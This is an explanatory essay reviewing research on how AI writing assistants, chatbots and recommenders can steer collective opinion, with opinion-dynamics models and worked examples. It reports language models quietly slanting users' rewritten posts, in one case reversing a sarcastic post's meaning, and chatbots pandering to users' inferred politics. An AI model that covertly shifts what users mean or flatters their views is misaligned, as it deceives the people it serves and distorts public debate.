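For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users a tool that rewrote their draft posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested how this kind of editing affects opinions. They asked nine language models to turn short human-written texts on 13 contested topics into social media posts that kept each writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored the original and rewritten texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

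Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models had broadly similar slants. In an extreme case, another model rewrote a sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax as an earnest warning about Arctic ice, raising the post's score from 0.21 to 0.97. The slant remains in the main analysis, which leaves out such reversals because few people would publish them. Asking a model for its own opinion is a poor way to detect the slant, since the models gave favourable opinions of atheism but edited posts against it.

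To study how a slant spreads, Tsirtsis and colleagues added an editor to the rule of Friedkin and Johnsen, in which people stay partly attached to their starting opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t)), \qquad f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is person $i$'s stubbornness, and $f$ turns the opinion someone holds into the opinion others read. The editor moves every post part of the way towards a fixed opinion $\nu$, so it acts like an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone follows.

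If everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the average opinion eventually shifts by the average change to a single post multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-m(1-\lambda)}.$$

Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, $\nu$ is 0.8, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way there. The average post then changes by only 0.04, but the long-run effect depends on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness | Long-run shift in the average opinion |
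|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 |
| close to 0 | close to 0.40 |

In the last row, the population ends up at the AI's position however light the editing is. Lighter editing only takes longer.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 per cent of whom let Gemma 3 edit everything they posted. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average change to a single post. In the simple formula, a ratio that high requires stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, so the result probably applies to people with little attachment to their starting opinions. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use such a system on a contested question. Some individuals' opinions kept changing after the average had settled.

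In another version, stubbornness and AI use change over time. People become less stubborn when they read opinions far from their starting one, and they use the AI less when their own opinion is far from the middle. The average opinion moved further towards the AI's slant when AI use dropped more steeply among people far from the middle, which is puzzling because the AI then edits fewer posts. The average moved less far when people lost their stubbornness more easily, which is also puzzling because less stubborn people moved further towards the slant in the version with fixed stubbornness. The paper explains neither result, so it is not yet clear how changes in stubbornness would alter the effect of a slanted editor.

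None of these simulations has a confidence bound, but we can add the editor to the five people after they have settled, with A and B at 0.15, C at 0.525, and D and E at 0.9. Suppose the editor is an AI that moves each opinion a fifth of the way towards 0.5 before the others read it. A reads B's opinion as 0.22 instead of 0.15 and moves to 0.185, and B does the same. D and E move inwards in the same way. After six rounds all five are within range of one another, and they end at 0.5.

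Nobody has targeted C. The editor reaches the closed-minded people directly, through the posts of those they already listen to, so it does not need the spillover of premise 4. If the AI moves posts towards 0.8 instead, all five people end at 0.8. But if it moves them halfway towards 0.8, A reads B's opinion as 0.475, which is out of range, so A and B stop hearing each other and stay at 0.15 permanently. In this example, a slight slant moves closed-minded people much further than a heavy one and would be harder for readers to notice.

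### Where a slant comes from

A platform can change its chatbot's slant by changing one sentence in the chatbot's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using the instructions X had published for this feature. Most of Grok's claims about pro-life posts supported the post, compared with 35 per cent of its claims about pro-choice posts. The researchers traced the difference to one of four guidelines, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, there was no significant slant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic, so the test shows how easily a platform can introduce a slant, but not how slanted Grok is in general.

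Slants can also arise without anyone choosing them. Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific, describes a test during Japan's February 2026 general election. Five AI models from three companies overwhelmingly advised voters with left-leaning positions to support the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could access online. If they are right, an outsider could perhaps influence AI advice just by publishing material that AI systems can easily find.

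The slant may also differ from reader to reader. In the audit *AI Pandering* (2026), simulated users with different political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok, which had to infer each user's ideology. The audit reports that the chatbots presented different political realities to different personas, and varied how far they agreed with users and how confidently they stated facts. An editor that behaved this way would have no single $\nu$, and could pull each camp towards a different point and keep the camps apart.

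### AI help that changes who talks to whom

AI help with writing can also bring people together without changing their opinions. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested this with 711 people in the US. Participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four over four three-minute rounds, and could change groups after each round. Some received suggested messages that firmly defended their own view. Others received suggestions that also took account of the rest of the group's views and looked for common ground.

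The study measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. It fell by 0.135 with the common-ground suggestions, while the one-sided suggestions did not change it significantly. The common-ground suggestions made conversations more positive, and groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more diverse. This happened even though a quarter of the participants never used a suggestion.

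Only 6.4 per cent of all participants changed their position at any point, so the AI changed who talked to whom but left the dispute as it was. Whether such mixing would eventually move opinions depends on whether people disregard the other side or just seldom meet it, and half an hour is too short to tell.

People who received the same advice as a written instruction, without suggested messages, did not become less segregated. Huq and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI's help mattered, but they ran that comparison months after the main experiment, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

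### Predictions that make people more alike

A platform that chooses content by predicting what people think also changes what they think, and later trains on the result. Researchers call this performative prediction. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, modelled it in three repeated steps. The platform shows each person content that matches its prediction of their opinion, $f_i$. This shifts the person's underlying opinion, $x_i^*$, to

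$$(1-\beta_i)\,x_i^* + \beta_i f_i,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the person's susceptibility to the platform. People then talk to their contacts under the rule of Friedkin and Johnsen, and the platform adopts the opinions they now express as its next predictions.

Suppose two friends have underlying opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. When they talk, each gives equal weight to the opinion they brought to the conversation and the friend's opinion. For both, $\beta$ is 0.5. Without the platform, they would be 0.20 apart after every conversation.

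| Round | Gap the platform predicted | Gap after they talked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.120 |

The prediction error falls from 0.4 to about 0.002. Some of the improvement is genuine, because the first prediction ignored the effect of conversation. But the system has also brought the friends closer together than they would otherwise have been. An engineer who looked only at the error would miss this effect and conclude that the system was getting to know its users.

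Wu and colleagues proved that when everyone is equally susceptible to the platform and has the same number of contacts, greater susceptibility reduces the variance of opinion without changing the average. As $\beta$ approaches 1, everyone agrees, even in networks where people would otherwise keep disagreeing. Full agreement therefore requires people to bring only the platform's last prediction to each conversation. At a more plausible $\beta$ of 0.5, the friends still disagree, but less.

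The feedback also makes it hard to confine an intervention to selected people. Suppose three people all start at 0, know one another, and give half the weight to others in conversation. The platform keeps predicting 1 for the first person, whose susceptibility is 0.5, and the second person ignores the platform. If the third person ignores it too, conversation alone moves the second person to 0.10. If the third person follows the platform fully, the platform keeps repeating that person's shifted opinion to them, and the second person ends at 0.15.

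A platform may also have no data on some users and guess their opinions from those of users it can observe. *How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026), by two of the model's authors, gives an example. If you look at five products and then buy a laptop, a stranger who looks at the same five may see a recommendation for that laptop. In the model, even someone who never listens to their contacts can be moved by them in this way.

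For the AI argument, this means that targeting one person may also change what others see. If an operator changes C's opinion and the platform then retrains on what C says, its predictions for A and B may change, and so may the content they see. This would look like spillover from C even if A and B had never listened to C. An experiment to test premise 4 would have to pause the platform's retraining.

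### A recommender that can confirm either answer

Feedback can also make opinions more extreme. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a single user with an opinion between −1 and 1, and news articles that are each at one end or the other. All recommended headlines influence the user, who is more likely to click on those that agree with their current opinion. The recommender shows the side with the higher share of clicks so far 95 per cent of the time, and the other side 5 per cent of the time.

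Take a user who starts at 0.3, in a simulation that gives equal weight to the starting opinion and to new articles. This user initially clicks on 65 per cent of positive articles and 35 per cent of negative ones. Early clicks are partly luck, though, and the recommender can settle on either side:

| | Mostly positive articles | Mostly negative articles |
|---|---|---|
| User's long-run opinion | 0.6 | −0.3 |
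| Clicks on positive articles | 80% | 35% |
| Clicks on negative articles | 20% | 65% |

In the right-hand column, the system has reversed the user's preference, and its records make negative articles look like the right recommendation. Showing an occasional positive article does not reveal the mistake, because by then the user prefers negative ones. In this simulation, the same could happen to any user who started between −0.9 and 0.9.

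To detect the influence, an operator could give some similar users a random mix of articles. In the model, their opinions would average 0.15, which shows that the recommender had moved people in both columns. The operator would lose clicks, because the random mix earns them only half the time, compared with 77 and 63.5 per cent for the two personalised feeds. Wu and colleagues add that a standard experiment may understate the platform's effect when people and predictions influence one another. This is presumably because some of the effect reaches the comparison group.

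The two models reach opposite conclusions about disagreement because their platforms offer different content. Wu and colleagues' platform can match each person's opinion exactly, while Rossi and colleagues' has only the two extremes. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated many users and a range of content. Populations that started out neutral polarised most easily, whereas the recommender did not further polarise those that were already polarised. Including neutral content reduced polarisation when only a few positions were on offer.

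*Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022) finds that personalised content generally leaves people with different opinions, and *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) finds that balancing personalisation with diversity counteracts clustering. In the bounded-confidence model from *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026), content-based recommendations split the network before opinions diverge, so an operator who watched only opinions would notice the split late.

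### Who chooses the target

An operator can use the same method to bring people together, drive them apart or win them over to one side. In Chen and Zaman's policy, switching from the first aim to the second takes only a change of sign. Outsiders may also struggle to tell which aim the operator has, since people who already wanted 0.74 would see the route that ended there as peacemaking.

Open-minded people are also the easiest to exploit. Once the camps have settled, A responds to nothing above 0.4, but C responds to content anywhere on the scale, so a propagandist with a message at 1 can't reach A directly but can reach C. If an operator compiles a list of receptive people to calm a dispute, anyone who steals, buys or inherits the list can use it to inflame the dispute.

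*Bounded Confidence* (Weber, Atran and Davis, 2022) warns that people's preference for contacts like themselves makes social media especially vulnerable to automated influence campaigns. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models elites who need majority support and can use AI to reshape what the public wants. As persuasion gets cheaper, the distribution of preferences becomes "an object of deliberate design".

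A chatbot can create a similar problem without a hostile operator. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) describe a theoretical model of an AI adviser that aims both to inform people and to please them. In the model, the advice is most distorted for people torn between what they think is true and what they would like to be true. These people may receive extreme messages, and Egorov thinks they are probably the most likely to ask an AI. They would also be natural candidates for a receptive group, because they have not made up their minds.

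### The case for intervening, and the case against

The strongest reason to intervene is that feeds influence opinion even when no one intervenes. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital democracy* explains that social media platforms have to select content somehow. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found that one way of selecting it moved users' opinions to the right. *AI and Social Media*, an economic analysis, argues that recommendations designed to maximise engagement make voters more polarised, and that parties then follow the voters.

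There is also no obviously neutral feed to return to, because calling a feed neutral relies on some theory of how people react to it. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) compares feeds in a simulation where distant opinions push people away. An even-handed feed, half of it from the other side, polarised the population most, with a variance of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for a feed of similar opinions. When distant opinions do not repel people in the same model, feeds of similar opinions hide disagreement from users without reducing it. Takács and colleagues found little repulsion in their experiments, so the first result may not apply to people.

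Some researchers would go further and use AI to improve political conversation. In Big Think's *Social media supercharged our disagreements. Could AI help us resolve them?*, the sociologist Christopher Bail argues for using generative AI to apply conflict mediation techniques to online disputes as they happen. This is easier to defend than steering, because both sides can see the help and ignore it.

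Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that engagement algorithms aren't solely to blame for the problems of social media and American democracy (Farrell 2024, *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*). If they are right, changing the feed might leave the main causes of a dispute in place.

There are also objections to agreement as a goal. A population can agree on a falsehood, as Golub and Jackson's work on averaging shows, and an operator who removes the dissenters removes the people most likely to notice the error. ELLIS Institute Tübingen suggests research into platform objectives that counter unintended uniformity, which is almost the opposite of the AI argument. People may also not want to agree. Those whose opinions would have to move from 0 to 0.74 have reason to prefer an open dispute to a settlement that somebody else planned.

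The objection to secrecy applies even when the outcome is good. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that AI companies should let users make informed, explicit choices about a model's political slant instead of quietly personalising it. It quotes US guidance that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Covertly steering a receptive group would violate that guidance, whatever the purpose.

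Regulators might have more room to act than these disagreements suggest. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that pursues an overall outcome by choosing who sees whom. The platform is indifferent to which users within a given class receive the information, so a regulator could protect particular users without obstructing the platform's aim. Regulators largely lose this freedom in bounded-confidence models, because the outcome depends on exactly who hears whom.

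### Whether disclosure would change the response

Disclosure could in principle cancel the effect of a slanted editor. If readers know that the AI moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.8, they can work out that a post at 0.28 started at 0.15. But they would need to know which posts the AI had edited. If they made the same correction to an unedited post at 0.15, they would place its writer slightly below 0, the bottom of the scale. A general notice that some posts may contain AI edits is therefore much less useful than a label on each edited post or a link to the original text.

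European law may not even require the notice. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's duty to disclose AI-generated text mainly covers publishers who inform the public on matters of public interest, so it probably does not apply to most platforms that offer editing tools. The Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but editing tools are not declared to have that purpose.

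Knowing that an AI is slanted doesn't recover all the information the slant removed. In Egorov and Sonin's model (*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, 2026), people who understand that the AI tailors its advice to please them can interpret that advice better, but their understanding can also make the advice less informative. People who don't understand this mistake flattery for information. If so, disclosing the slant would protect readers from being misled without making the AI a better source.

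Disclosing the targeting could lower both the weight C gives the content and A and B's bound towards C, which the steering example holds fixed. The experiments on disclosure don't establish how much either would fall, but an operator could find out by telling everyone involved before sending the first message. If the steering then failed, it could have worked only while A, B and C didn't know about it, so they could not have given informed consent.
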